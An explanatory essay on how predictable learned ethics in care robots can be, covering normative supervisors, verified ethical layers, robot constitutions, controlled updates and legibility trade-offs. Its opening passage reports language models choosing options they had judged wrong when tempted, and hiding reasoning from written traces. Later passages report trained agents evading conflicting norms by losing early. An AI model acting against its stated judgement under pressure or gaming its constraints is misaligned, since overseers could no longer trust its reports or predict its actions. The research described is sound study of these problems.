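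The study recorded what models said they would do when nothing was at stake for them. Reblitz-Richardson recorded which option models picked under pressure, using 248 scenarios with temptations such as Dana's bonus. Each scenario had a matching version without the temptation. OLMo-3 chose the option it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the screening, more often than in the matching versions. Two of the five models showed this gap, and both moved closer to their own judgement when they reasoned about what was at stake before choosing.

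The two studies are consistent, because a model can say "I would report it" without facing the consequences of reporting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do widens sharply once they act on their own. A nurse who asks the robot about its intentions during a quiet afternoon may therefore get an answer that sounds sincere but doesn't match what the robot does under pressure, for example if the manufacturer has also told it to limit its messages. Engineers who read a model's written reasoning to anticipate its actions face a related difficulty. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning.

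### From written answers to physical action

Most of this evidence comes from models that read a description and pick an answer. In a robot, a similar model may choose the plan, so its general leanings could well carry over. If the model favours safety over privacy in 8,707 illustrated scenes, a robot following its plans would be unlikely to do the opposite. The exact rates at which it makes each choice are much less likely to carry over.

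One reason is that a written description leaves out the scene. Besides questioning the twelve models directly, Li and colleagues had them play an android in *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids and their human owners. They compared each model's choices in the game, which has images and dialogue, with its choices in a bare written version of the same dilemma. Nine models' choices differed significantly. The game adds a story as well as images, so the images may not be the only cause, and newer models might be more consistent. But *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that images can bypass safety training that works on text. A care robot that responds well to a patient's typed refusal may do worse when it sees the patient frowning in a dim room with the television on.

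Another reason is that a robot's movements may not match its written plan. Some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the internal workings of one such model. The model's written plan then named the other arm, but the arm it would have moved stayed the same. The experiment used only recorded data, not a moving robot. Still, it means that a nurse who reads "accept the refusal" in a robot's plan can't be certain that the robot will withdraw the tray.

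None of these experiments put learned ethics into a moving robot and recorded its choices with real patients. Han and colleagues supplied the list of possible actions, but a robot in a home would have to generate its own, after first recognising, perhaps from a mumbled reply, that the patient had refused. Errors at either stage might make its choices less predictable than those in the tests. A robot with only three possible responses might equally be easier to predict than a model with seven.

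### Learning that makes a robot easier to predict

People also learn and change. A nurse may become stricter after one of her patients has a stroke, and agencies often send a different nurse altogether, yet nobody demands that nurses never change. This is a fair objection to banning all change in robots. But a nurse's new habits affect only her own patients, and she can usually tell them, if asked, that she has become more careful. When a company updates its software, every robot it has sold can change overnight, and the makers may not know about some of the effects.

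A robot's surroundings can change even after it stops learning. As the patient's illness progresses, her speech may become slurred and her reasons for refusing may change. Her refusals then resemble the tested cases less and less, so the old test results become less useful for predicting what the robot will do.

Adapting to an observer can also make a robot more predictable to that observer, as Dragan and Srinivasa concluded about the way HERB reached for a bottle. The same could be true of reminders. If the patient says "later", she may mean after lunch, while the robot's factory setting is to wait half an hour. If the robot learns what she means, it will do what she already expects. She could learn the half-hour rule instead, but that is harder if her memory is poor or the rule has many exceptions.

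People can learn to predict a robot that adapts to them only if its habits settle down. Suppose a patient gets used to a reminder after half an hour just as the robot starts waiting until after lunch. Each has adapted to the other's old behavior, so for a while she will predict the robot less accurately than if it had never learned.

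## Methods for keeping a learned ethics within known limits

A manufacturer can let a robot learn and still put explicit limits on what it does. People who know the limits can rely on them without understanding the rest of the machine. Bertram Malle argued in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that knowing a community's norms makes its members far more predictable to one another, and that a robot could treat norms as constraints when it plans its actions. Malle also expected a robot with one job to need fewer norms than a person. An elder-care robot, for example, doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten.

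### Learning a principle from settled cases

The Andersons' medicine robot follows a short principle that software inferred from ethicists' verdicts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) explains how such software works. The software scores each action on every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Ethicists say which of two actions is better, and the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's to produce a *case*.

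In an invented example, ethicists judge two refusals. The first number stands for preventing harm and the second for respecting autonomy.

- The patient refuses a heart drug for the second time. Notifying the nurse scores (1, −1) and accepting the refusal scores (−1, 1). The ethicists prefer notifying, so the case is (2, −2).
- The patient refuses a vitamin. Notifying scores (0, −1) and accepting scores (0, 1). The ethicists prefer accepting, so the case is (0, 2).

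The program also reverses each case, which gives two wrong answers, (−2, 2) and (0, −2). It begins with a principle so general that every answer passes, then raises the minimum score for each duty until the wrong answers fail. If a right answer fails too, the program adds another clause to let it back in. From these two cases it learns to prefer an action that is either

- at least one degree better at preventing harm, or
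- no more than one degree worse on either duty.

Anderson and Anderson's own example is about when a car should take over from its driver. Its first two cases have the same numbers, except that staying in lane replaces preventing harm, and the program derived the same two clauses from them.

The principle can now decide other refusals:

| Refusal | Harm prevention: notifying minus accepting | Autonomy: notifying minus accepting | What the principle prefers |
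|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 0 | −2 | Accepting |
| Heart drug, second refusal | 2 | −2 | Notifying |
| Antibiotic, first refusal | 1 | −2 | Neither |

In the antibiotic case, notifying satisfies the first clause and accepting satisfies the second, so the principle ranks them equally. A regulator who read the two clauses could find this gap before the robot entered anyone's home and ask the ethicists to judge a case that would close it.

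Each clause of the principle can also be traced to the cases that produced it. A patient who objects to a message could ask to see the heart-drug case and dispute the ethicists' verdict. She would find it harder to predict the next message, because the outcome depends on numbers she doesn't see. Anderson and Anderson leave time and probability out of the principle and treat them as influences on those numbers.

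The example also leaves out privacy. GenEth can expose a missing duty only if somebody enters the right cases. Suppose two refusals have identical numbers, but the ethicists want the robot to notify in the first case and not in the second, because the second patient had asked it to keep her refusals private. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to add a duty or use a finer scale.

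The evidence that the learned principles are sound is old and limited. In the 2014 test, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, one of them medication reminders. They agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and the project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed with it every time. The other four agreed 85% of the time. A majority agreed with the program on every question, but the most disputed subject was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is close to the case of the refused medicine. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, a home-care robot would have to refer some refusals to a person.

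### Checking each action against explicit norms

Another approach keeps the robot's learned *policy*, the rule that selects its actions, but filters the actions it can choose from. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes such a filter for a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man by collecting rewards. At each step, the *normative supervisor* removes the actions that would break a norm, and the policy picks from the rest.

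In a simplified example, a home-care robot with a supervisor must decide what to do next. The patient has refused a vitamin, and the robot has already reminded her twice.

1. *Candidate actions.* The robot can remind her again, accept the refusal, notify the nurse or phone her daughter.
2. *Norm check.* The supervisor translates the situation and the norms into logical statements. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from such statements, works out which actions the norms forbid. One norm forbids telling anyone outside the care team about a refusal. The supervisor needs a further statement that phoning the daughter *counts as* telling an outsider, because the norm doesn't mention phones or daughters. Another norm allows two reminders per dose.
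3. *Permitted set.* The robot may accept the refusal or notify the nurse.
4. *Choice.* The policy expects a reward of 9 from phoning the daughter, 6 from accepting, 4 from notifying and 2 from reminding. The robot accepts the refusal, which is the best of the permitted actions.

Now suppose she has refused a heart drug, again after two reminders, and has asked the robot not to tell the nurse. Two more norms apply: the robot must report repeated refusals of heart drugs, and it must not tell the nurse anything the patient wants kept from her. Every action now breaks at least one norm. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by counting the norms each action complies with and subtracting the number it violates.

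| Action | Norms it breaks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remind again | Two reminders per dose; report repeated refusals | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Accept the refusal | Report repeated refusals | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Notify the nurse | Keep the patient's secret | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Phone the daughter | Tell no outsiders; report repeated refusals | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Accepting and notifying break the same number of norms, so the supervisor leaves the choice between them to the learned policy. The explicit norms have ruled out two poor options, but the policy still decides between the patient's health and her privacy, which is probably the choice people most want to foresee. The count also treats all norms alike, so an action that breaks one grave norm scores better than one that breaks two trivial ones. Designers can prevent this particular tie by ranking the two norms in advance, since the logic lets one norm override another.

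Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man in batches of 100 games. Players can earn points by eating ghosts that are temporarily vulnerable, but the norm forbade this. Without the supervisor, a program that had learned to eat ghosts ate an average of 1.7 per game and won 87 games. With the supervisor, it ate none and won 92.

When the norm protected only the blue ghost, Pac-Man still ate it once in 100 games. The supervisor's log of violations helped to show how. Pac-Man sometimes ate a ghost in the same move as the pellet that makes ghosts vulnerable. The supervisor did not classify such a move as forbidden because the ghost was not yet vulnerable when the move began. The researchers added a norm that steered Pac-Man away from four risky places, and the next 100 games had no violations, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. A care robot could fail in the same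 way. If it left a message on the patient's tablet and her daughter read it, the robot would have told an outsider, but no rule would have identified leaving the message as telling.

With the supervisor in place, anyone who has read the norms can therefore foresee that the robot won't phone the daughter, as long as it recognises the situation and some permitted action is available. They can't foresee which permitted action it will choose. Neufeld later pointed out that the supervisor blocks only immediate violations. The robot might use up both reminders within five minutes and have no permitted way to remind the patient an hour later.

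Engineers can make a filtered robot easier to predict by specifying what it does after something goes wrong. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes filters that check an action after the policy has chosen it and replace it with a fixed default if it is forbidden. If the default is "ask the nurse", people can predict that the robot will do so whenever the filter rejects an action. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) discusses duties that take effect when an agent has failed in another duty. For example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, it ought to order supplies. Similarly, a robot that told the nurse something against the patient's wishes could have a duty to tell the patient at once.

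#### Training with penalties

An agent can also learn to avoid violations that lie several steps ahead if it loses points for them during training. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor to decide when to penalize the agent. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended the use of penalties to neural networks, which can handle much more complicated situations. In their version of Pac-Man, programs trained without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With a penalty for eating ghosts, the average fell below 0.01. Each figure comes from 20 separately trained programs that played 10,000 games each.

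Conflicting norms had less predictable results. The researchers penalised programs for eating any ghost, and also for reaching 100 points without having eaten one. The second norm had priority. They then trained programs with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, using the same penalties for both.

| Algorithm | Reached 100 points without eating a ghost | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
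| PPO | 4% of games | 1.03 | 82% |
| DQN | 41% of games | 0.09 | 18% |

The PPO programs usually followed the more important norm. The DQN programs broke neither norm in at least half their games, which is possible only if those games ended before the score reached 100, so they often avoided the conflict by losing early. A care robot trained with conflicting penalties might also avoid the conflict, for example by not offering a dose that the patient is likely to refuse.

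Giving one norm absolute priority isn't always a solution. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions, and which will stay in the garage if driving carries any risk and the garage carries none. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. This gives a measured rate of violations, which helps a regulator who wants to know the odds but doesn't guarantee the patient a limit.

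Other researchers include probabilities in the norms. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's task as a reward to maximise and states the norms in a logic that can express probabilities. A norm could then require at least a 95% chance that a message about a heart drug reaches the nurse within an hour.

### Simulating consequences and proving the choice

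Norms must specify beforehand which actions are wrong. Alan Winfield's robots instead simulate each action and compare the predicted results. The component that does this, a *consequence engine*, is hand-written, but engineers can put it on top of a learned controller.

In a 2014 experiment by Winfield and colleagues, a small wheeled robot headed for a target while other robots, standing in for people, moved towards a hole. A safe outcome scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. If all its actions were equally safe for the "human", the robot carried on with its task. Otherwise it chose the action that was least bad for the human, even if that meant a collision. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports that the robot always saved a single human, but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

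To prove that the engine chooses as its designers intend, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt it in a form suitable for *model checking*, in which software explores every state a system could reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. On a grid of 25 squares, they proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell into the hole. In the same simulation, one of the two humans fell with a probability of 72%, because the hole was often in the way. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't cover humans the robot can't reach.

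They also checked the engine on its own, with four possible actions and every combination of predicted outcomes. It chose an action predicted to put a human in the hole only when all the other actions were predicted to do so too.

#### What the 2019 proof covered

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. The other ran an ethical layer that simulated possible tasks about once a second. If every task left the human too close to danger, the layer generated three more, each taking the robot to a point where it could intercept the human. It then ranked the tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The researchers chose these laws as a simple illustration, not as a good code of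 ethics.

In the trials, the robot walked towards a dangerous object when ordered to. When the human was heading for the same object, the robot ignored its order and intercepted the human first. The researchers then proved three properties of the component that makes the choice. Compared with any alternative in the model:

- if the chosen task puts the human in significant danger, the alternative puts the human in greater danger;
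- if the chosen task leaves the robot further from where it was ordered to go, the alternative is more dangerous for the human;
- if the chosen task is more dangerous for the robot, the alternative either strays much further from the order or is much more dangerous for the human.

With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three tasks, it had about 1.7 million states and each proof took 64 to 77 hours.

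These proofs rest on several assumptions. The checker took the robot's beliefs and its comparisons of the tasks as inputs and tried the possible combinations, so the proofs show only that the choice is right given the robot's beliefs, which may be false. For three tasks, the researchers also had to assume that the comparisons were consistent, meaning that if task A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. Without that assumption, the check was still unfinished when they stopped it after a week. The checker examined a model extracted automatically from the program, not the program itself.

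The proof also covers only three tasks. Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is enough because the layer generates three more when it needs them. But in the rescue trial, the robot compared five: the three interception points and the two objects in the room. The result probably extends to five, since the component compares tasks in pairs.

The trials also made sensing unusually easy. Four cameras tracked markers on the robots and the objects, and the simulation assumed that a human always walks straight to an object and doesn't know which ones are dangerous. Sensing is much harder in a home, where a robot that mistakes "later" for "no" could notify the nurse and still satisfy every proved property.

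This method therefore suits an engineer or regulator who wants to know that the robot will never knowingly choose the worse option. The patient learns less from it, since she can't see the robot's beliefs, on which the guarantee depends. The method also requires a number for everything that matters, and loss of privacy is harder to measure than distance from danger. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that their 2015 engine was too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home, because it rated an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

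### Written constitutions for robots

Robots that use language models can take their rules in ordinary language. Researchers at Google DeepMind call a list of such rules a robot constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), they had models write the rules from data instead of writing abstract laws like Asimov's by hand. The models generated rules to counter undesirable situations and then summarised those rules. An automatic process then amended the rules based on how they would work in altered situations.

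A rule in a care robot's constitution might begin as "Accept a patient's refusal of medicine". If the process raised the case of a patient delirious with fever, the rule might be amended to "Respect a patient's choices unless she can't understand their consequences". The researchers found that amendments tended to make constitutions more general. General rules help in situations that nobody listed, but they are less useful for predicting what the robot will do. A patient can foresee what the first version requires, but under the second she has to guess how the model will judge her understanding.

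To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a large collection of situations in words and images used to measure whether a model recognises undesirable behaviour. With the best generated constitution, a model's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. That score dates from March 2025, and current models may well do better. It measures how a model judges described situations, not how a robot behaves.

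A constitution is the easiest of these limits for a patient to read, but it constrains the robot's actions least directly. It works only if the model interprets the rules as people expect and then follows them, whereas the normative supervisor removes forbidden actions before the policy can choose them. Most of the models that Han and colleagues tested couldn't reliably follow even a short instruction about which value to put first. A manufacturer could combine the two methods, using a constitution to guide ordinary choices and a filter to block the few things the robot must never do.

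### Controlling changes after release

Any of these limits can fail when the robot changes. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by leaving the version in people's homes unchanged while it trains a new one elsewhere. Before releasing the new version, it can run recorded refusals through both and compare their decisions. The recorders that Winfield and Jirotka proposed could supply the records, if patients agree. Where the decisions differ, somebody has to judge whether the change is an improvement. The test should also include situations missing from the records, such as a patient who is fasting.

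What else needs checking depends on the method:

- *Learned principles.* Engineers can compare the old and new principles clause by clause, and see which cases caused a change.
- *A norm filter.* The norms stay in force when the policy changes, but they may not cover new abilities. If an update lets the robot send photographs, the supervisor needs a statement that sending a photograph of untouched pills counts as telling someone about a refusal.
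- *A verified choice.* The proof survives if the component that chooses is unchanged. A new speech recogniser can still change what the robot believes. Bremner and colleagues mention software that monitors a running robot and detects when the assumptions behind a proof no longer hold.
- *A constitution.* The text can stay the same while a new model interprets it differently, so the manufacturer has to retest everything.

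Notice of a change should describe what people will see. "From Monday, the robot will tell the nurse after one refused antibiotic instead of two" would help the patient, unlike "Version 4.2 improves adherence support." A nurse who supervises 20 homes also needs to know which version is running in each, and how to restore the old one.

Some learning can continue in the home if the manufacturer sets fixed limits on it. The robot might learn to wait between 15 minutes and three hours before it repeats a reminder, but it could not change who receives reports of refusals or how many refusals prompt a report. The patient then gets reminders at times that suit her, and the nurse can still assume that the absence of a report means the same thing in every home.

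The EU's AI Act favours planned changes of this kind. A system that the Act classes as high-risk has to pass an assessment before it goes on sale, and another after any "substantial modification". If the system keeps learning once it is on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Changes to the reminder delay within a preset range could qualify as planned changes. If the robot began telling relatives about refusals, and the provider hadn't planned for this, it would probably need a new assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning.

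The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe any changes the provider has planned. The provider must give these instructions to the organisation that uses the robot, such as a home-care company, so it may be up to that company to tell the patient.

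## What legibility costs and what it gains

Suppose a care robot says "I'm going to tell the nurse" and waits ten seconds before sending the message. A robot that sends the message at once is quicker. But the patient may use those ten seconds to say "No, I meant after lunch", which saves the nurse a pointless phone call. Whether the pause improves the robot's performance depends on what performance means:

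- *Efficiency of the robot alone* is how quickly and cheaply it does its own part of a task.
- *Joint success* is how well the robot and the people around it do the task together, counting the people's time and effort.
- *Moral performance* is how often, and in how serious cases, the robot makes the right choice by a stated standard.

The pause lowers the robot's efficiency and probably raises joint success. It may also raise moral performance if the robot often mishears people.

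### Slower robots and faster teams

An exaggerated path is less efficient than the direct one, and a trust region only limits the loss. The exaggeration has no benefit if nobody is watching the robot.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how a robot's motion affects a person working alongside it. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to gather ingredients from bins of the same colour, so they couldn't start until they had worked out which cup it was reaching for. Everyone did the task with predictable motion, legible motion and *functional* motion, which only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The program that plans functional motion tries out random arm positions, so the arm may twist about on the way.

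The main test was the third of four orders, when the possible cups stood close together. People identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. They took longest with functional motion, which also made the whole order take significantly longer than predictable motion did. People rated functional motion worst on fluency, trust and every other scale. One participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up with the robot.

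The advantage of legible motion over predictable motion mostly disappeared by the end of the order. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people picked the right colour early and then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve people preferred legible motion overall, although their ratings of the two kinds did not differ significantly. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage because the direct path already made the goal clear.

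Dragan and colleagues made all the movements last equally long, so the robot took no longer to follow the legible path even though it was longer. They also generated several functional paths and used the least legible one, so functional motion may usually go better than it did in this experiment.

A 2026 experiment measured the extra time that legible motion takes, which the tea study had held fixed. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, 15 people used a game controller to steer a robot arm towards one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, while the arm inferred which box they wanted and helped them reach it. With ordinary help, the arm took the shortest path, and with legible help, it moved in a way that showed which box it had inferred.

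| Average result | Ordinary help | Legible help |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the box | 9.9 seconds | 11.1 seconds |
| Effort at the controller | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| How intuitive the robot seemed (1 to 10) | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| How well they worked together (1 to 10) | 5.3 | 8.2 |

Each reach took 12% longer but needed 27% less effort. That trade-off suits people whose hands tire easily, the kind of user the researchers have in mind. A busy nurse using the same arm might prefer faster reaches.

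More legibility did not always help. In a simulated version, the program paused halfway and asked 20 people which goal it had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary help (hardly better than guessing), 96% with moderately legible help and 99% with the most legible help. People found the most legible setting more intuitive than the moderate one but no better to work with, and some thought it too assertive. The study didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. The robot takes more control as its confidence grows, so a mistaken robot could be harder to overrule, even though the person would see the mistake sooner.

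Both experiments suggest that legible behavior helps when people don't already know the robot's aim and still have time to act on what they learn. The care robot's announcement meets both conditions if it comes before the message. An announcement afterwards is honest, but it comes too late for the patient to stop the nurse from finding out.

### Trusted explanations and capable robots

An explanation can also cost performance, if engineers have to replace the parts of a robot that work best with parts that are easier to explain. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, looked for this conflict by measuring the two things separately. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations recorded with a glove that sensed force. It had two components:

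- A *symbolic planner* learned which sequences of steps, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, tend to open a bottle.
- A *haptic model*, a set of neural networks, chose the next step from the forces on the robot's gripper.

The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times with either component alone and with both together. It was significantly more successful with both than with either one. Overall, the two components did not differ significantly, though the haptic model did better on the bottle with the most complicated lock, which the robot had to pinch in particular places.

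The researchers then divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once, but the groups saw different explanations. They rated how far they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Then they watched new videos without explanations and picked the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
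|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Written summary at the end | 70.1 | 59% |
| Live display of forces | 75.7 | 54% |
| Live display of the planner's steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Both live displays | 82.6 | 64% |

The paper concludes that the explanations best suited to winning trust don't necessarily come from the components that contribute most to performance. This is true in a narrow sense, because the forces mattered a great deal for the hardest bottle but showing them to people did not significantly raise trust. However, the two components together ranked highest for both success and trust, and the difference in trust between the planner's display and the force display was not significant. The study is therefore poor evidence that capable robots have to be harder to trust. It does show that engineers can't assume people will trust a robot more if they see the component that contributes most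 to its performance.

A manufacturer might be tempted to display only the popular component. For example, a care robot's screen could show "refusal, second refusal, notify nurse" while a neural network decided from the patient's tone of voice what counted as a refusal. The display would be accurate but would omit the step most likely to go wrong.

Trust and predictability do not always rise together. The written summary significantly improved people's predictions but did not change their trust. The planner's display, with or without the display of forces, raised trust by about 10 points. Every group had seen the same one success and one failure, so the increase came from the display rather than from a better record.

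The trust gained from an explanation may not last. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, so that the researchers could detect trust from behaviour. People who received an explanation trusted the robot more at first, but after several trials those who had received none trusted it just as much. These changes did not show up in participants' survey answers. If the same holds in homes, an explanation might do most for trust in the first week, but it would still help people find mistakes after that.

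### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Success is easier to measure in opening bottles or reaching for boxes than in moral decisions. Predictability may also reduce moral performance more than it reduces performance on these physical tasks, because a rule that families can remember will sometimes be wrong. The companies that make language models have argued publicly about how far to rely on such rules. Their arguments are about software, but they also apply to a robot that has to choose between a rule and its own assessment of a refusal.

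In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and conduct it wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith compare clear rules with judgement. Rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Bright lines also make a model's actions easier to test. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. With judgement, a model can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, but its behaviour is somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate.

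Anthropic generally prefers that Claude use judgement rather than follow rules, but it has a short list of things Claude must never do. Askell and Carlsmith think rules make most sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. By these tests, a care robot should have a fixed rule against restraining patients, because a mistake could injure someone. It should probably also have a rule about who is told of a refusal, since relatives would otherwise keep pressing it to tell them. It could use its judgement about when to repeat a reminder.

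They also worry that a model may learn more from a rule than the rule itself. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about people's needs. A robot trained to report whenever someone refuses a second time, even if they are only refusing vitamins, could learn the same lesson and apply it in situations the rule doesn't cover. This is a reason to explain rules to a model during training. It is a much weaker objection to rules that a separate norm check enforces, because the model doesn't have to learn them.

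OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives explicit rules a larger role. It argues that specific guidance reduces variation between similar cases, and that published rules let people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. It adds that greater intelligence won't make rules unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. OpenAI accepts that rules can't cover everything, and expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broader dispositions, such as avoiding bad surprises.

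A member of OpenAI's alignment team, writing personally in *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, thinks Anthropic's list of the benefits of rules leaves out one of the most important, which is that people can debate a rule, decide on it and then all follow it, including those who voted against it. Models would still need judgement in unforeseen situations, but they would use it as judges do, to interpret the rules people had made. The residents of a care home could meet to discuss whether the robot should report a resident's first refusal of an antibiotic, but they would find it much harder to discuss a tendency spread across a neural network's parameters.

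Written principles can still help people predict a model's choices. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, much of the constitution lacks clear-cut rules, but its definitions, examples and ranking of priorities contribute to transparency, though less than they could. The two companies' models may also differ less than their documents do. The writer from OpenAI put test questions to both ChatGPT and Claude and found the answers more similar than different.

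### When a rule that makes more mistakes is better

None of these documents estimates how many fewer good decisions a robot makes when it follows a predictable rule. An invented example shows what data such an estimate would need. Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of the care robot on 1,000 refusals. The first follows a simple rule, makes the wrong choice 80 times and surprises the family 50 times. The second follows a learned policy, makes the wrong choice 40 times and surprises the family 250 times.

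Suppose a surprise is *s* times as bad as an error. The rule then scores 80 + 50*s* and the learned policy scores 40 + 250*s*, where lower is better. The learned policy makes 40 fewer errors but causes 200 more surprises, so the two are equally good when 200*s* = 40, or *s* = 0.2. If a surprise is more than one fifth as bad as an error, the rule is better, although it makes twice as many errors.

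| Cost of one surprise | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85 | 65 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 165 |

The manufacturer might do better with a mixture, in which the robot follows the rule unless its learned policy gives a very high probability that the rule is wrong. Suppose this leaves 50 errors and 100 surprises. If a surprise counts as 0.2 of an error, the mixture's total is 70, against 90 for either of the others. With these figures, the mixture is the best of the three if a surprise counts as between about 0.07 and 0.6 of an error.

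The sum leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions could reverse the result.

The sum treats all errors alike, though a few may be much worse than the rest. Suppose one grave error, such as accepting a refusal that leads to a stroke, is as bad as 50 ordinary ones. If the rule's 80 errors include one grave one and the learned policy's 40 include three, the errors alone are as bad as 129 ordinary errors under the rule and 187 under the policy. The rule would then be better even if surprises did no harm. If instead the rule made three grave errors and the policy one, a surprise would have to be about 0.7 times as bad as an ordinary error before the rule was better. The number of grave errors therefore matters most, but it is also the figure the manufacturer knows least about, because a test on 1,000 refusals can't reliably distinguish one grave error from three.

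The patient suffers most of the errors, and her family may suffer most of the surprises. Adding errors and surprises into one total lets a convenience for her daughter offset a mistake about the patient's medicine. The errors may also be concentrated among a few patients. If 30 of the rule's 80 errors happen to patients with slurred speech, those patients have a complaint that the total doesn't show. Someone who thinks a patient has a right to know who will hear about her refusals will object to giving violations of that right a numerical weight.

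People can prevent some mistakes if they can predict them. If the nurse knows that the rule never reports refused eye drops, she can phone about the eye drops herself. If she prevents 30 of the rule's errors this way, the rule makes only 10 more errors than the learned policy, and the break-even weight of a surprise falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The learned policy's errors are harder to catch if nobody can predict where they will happen.

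Families may learn to predict the learned policy if it stays the same. If the learned policy surprised them 100 times in the next 1,000 refusals and the rule surprised them only 10 times, the break-even cost would rise to 0.44. This favours the learned policy, but only if the robot has stopped learning or its changes are small enough for families to keep up.

### Must a readable model be less accurate?

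In the example, the more accurate robot is also the more surprising one. Many engineers have assumed that this is normal, and that a model simple enough for people to follow must be less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called this assumption a myth in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin's claim is mainly about tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. Rudin argued that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on such data, once somebody has prepared it properly. One of the examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its formula is secret, but a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

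Rudin also argued more generally that, because data are limited, many different models usually fit them almost equally well. If that set of good models is large, it probably contains one that people can understand. Rudin acknowledged that finding it can take heavy computation and expert knowledge of the subject.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether simple rules can match complex models, because it is right only about two times in three, and two models can easily tie when the outcome is hard to predict from the data. Raw images and sound also differ from tables, and neural networks have long been far better than short lists of rules at recognising a face or a spoken word. Rudin answered that networks can also be built to show their reasoning, for instance by pointing out the parts of a picture that resemble known examples, but this explains much less than a short list of rules does.

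The last reply is that simple models may not be easier to understand. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested this in 2022, in *It's Just Not That Simple*, partly by asking people to anticipate what a model would output. They found that people could understand black-box models about as well as supposedly interpretable ones, and that more information about a model sometimes confused them. A nurse who can read every clause of a rule may still struggle to work out what it requires when five clauses apply at once.

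The medicine-bottle robot is evidence for both sides. Its readable planner did about as well as its neural networks, as Rudin would expect, but the robot opened more bottles with both than with either alone.

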